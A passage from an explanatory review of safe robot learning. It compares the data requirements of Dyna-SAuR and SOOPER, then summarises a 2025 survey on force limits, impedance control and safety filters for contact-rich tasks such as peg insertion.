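The count also leaves out any failures during the collection of initial data. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 steps of this data for the cart and 4 million for the walker, and Eisele and colleagues collected them without any safety constraints. They took a controller that kept the robot upright, added noise to its commands, and replaced every second command with a random one. At fifty commands a second, 4 million steps would take a real walker 22 hours. If it fell once a minute, it would fall more than 1,300 times before the count began.

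The comparison between methods is still fair in this respect, because the others received the same amount of data or training before the count started. The data could also come from old recordings, if there are enough of them. But Dyna-SAuR does not really need less preparation than SOOPER for a complicated robot. It needs a very large data set instead of a cautious policy, and in these experiments a stabilising controller still had to produce that data.

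There is good evidence that, on the simpler task, the filter relied on its model only where the model was accurate. Eisele and colleagues checked the cart's model at thousands of states, with 32 different forces at each, and the error was below 0.01 for every prediction the method had marked as reliable. The model was also accurate in many places the method had not marked, so the filter was stricter than necessary. Nobody has yet reported a similar check, or a failure count, for Dyna-SAuR on a real robot.

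### When the robot has to touch things

Penalizing every collision makes no sense if the robot's job is to push a peg into a hole. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for jobs that need continuous, changing contact, such as grinding, cutting vegetables or massaging a person. For these tasks, safety means keeping the force within limits, which can cover how strong it is, how quickly it rises and how long it lasts. The limits can differ between a metal bracket and a painted surface.

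Limiting the average force is a poor safeguard here too. If a robot inserts 99 pegs with a peak force of 5 newtons each and one with 200, the average peak is only about 7 newtons, but the one hard push may crack the part.

Contact also makes forces very sensitive to small errors in position. If an arm rigidly holds its position against a surface with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an error of 1 millimetre produces a force of

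100,000 × 0.001 = 100 newtons

Many robots therefore use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. With a spring stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the same error produces only about 0.5 newtons of force. But a soft arm is less precise, since 5 newtons of friction would stop it a centimetre short of its target. The best stiffness depends on the task. Engineers have traditionally found it by trial and error, but many of the methods in the survey let the robot learn it. The learned policy sets a target position, force or stiffness, and a conventional controller turns it into motor commands.

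Safe learning is harder in such tasks because the equations of motion change abruptly when the arm touches something, and again when the object starts to slide. Zhang and colleagues point out that a safety formula that works for free movement often stops being valid at that moment. SOOPER's smoothness assumptions have the same problem. In the stiff-surface example, the force rises from zero to 100 newtons within a millimetre, so a limit that allows for such a jump would make the robot extremely cautious everywhere else.

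The survey divides the problem into what happens before contact and what happens after. Before contact, a robot can use safety filters, precomputed safe sets or a backup policy to avoid hitting something too hard. After contact, it relies more on a compliant controller and hard force limits. Methods with the strongest guarantees generally need an accurate model. Methods that learn from data adapt better to unexpected contact, but their safety is limited by how broad their training was.

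Robots that take instructions in plain language still need these force limits. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, may correctly identify a cable as fragile but pull on it too hard. Zhang and colleagues write that physical safety still depends on the controller or filter below the language model. They also note that recordings of failed and nearly failed contacts are scarce, so these models have few examples of what to avoid.

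No shared benchmark tests these approaches on the same contact task under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell which is safest for a given job. Zhang and colleagues instead rated six kinds of method from 1 to 5 on criteria such as the strength of the guarantee and the amount of data needed. Two of the researchers scored the methods separately and then settled their differences, so the ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements.
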